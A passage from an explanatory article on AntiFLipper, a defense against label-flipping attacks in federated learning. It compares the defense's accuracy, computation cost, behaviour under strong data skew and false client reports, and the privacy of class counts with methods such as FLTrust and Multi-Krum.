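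The differences between the other methods are less certain. In an earlier version of the same paper, with the same α and share of attackers, LFighter reached 64.6% and Multi-Krum only 44.1%, the reverse of their later order. FLTrust's result also depends on how it treats the network's normalization layers, and a variant adapted to them reached 57.8%. Because they did only three runs, Rahman and colleagues do not claim that small differences are significant. The developers also ran the comparison themselves, as with most comparisons in this field.

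Testing an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the test adds roughly 11% to the training computation of clients that make three passes over their data. In the earlier version, testing on only a tenth of the data reduced this to about 1% without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The server's second check also takes little computation because it covers only the last layer.

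### Strong skew, false reports and privacy

At α = 0.1 and without attackers, the class correction fixed the worst problem with raw reports, and AntiFLipper excluded no honest clients. It was still less accurate than FedAvg (54.3% compared with 57.6%). Since it excluded no one, the lower accuracy probably came from unequal trust weights, or from ignoring how much data each client had.

When the attackers reported honestly, AntiFLipper found 23 of 24 across the three runs, though it needed more rounds than at α = 1. In every run, the attack success rate was lower with AntiFLipper than with every other method.

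False reports are a much greater problem under strong skew. The server can hardly tell from a report alone whether it is true, so detection depends mainly on the last-layer check. When honest clients' updates already point in many directions, that check can't reliably separate malicious clients from honest ones, and most malicious clients that send false reports go undetected. Rahman and colleagues describe this as an unsolved conflict, because the correction that protects honest clients with unusual data also helps hide attackers. A server with its own labelled examples doesn't depend on clients' honesty in this way, but FLTrust and peer-relative screening also did worse as data became more uneven.

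The counts also reveal how many examples of each class a client has, which may be sensitive. A hospital's counts, for instance, could show how many of its patients have a certain disease. Rahman and colleagues have suggested but not yet built a version that uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the clients' combined counts. The server would send the estimated class accuracies to the clients, and each client would calculate its own shortfall and return that single number.
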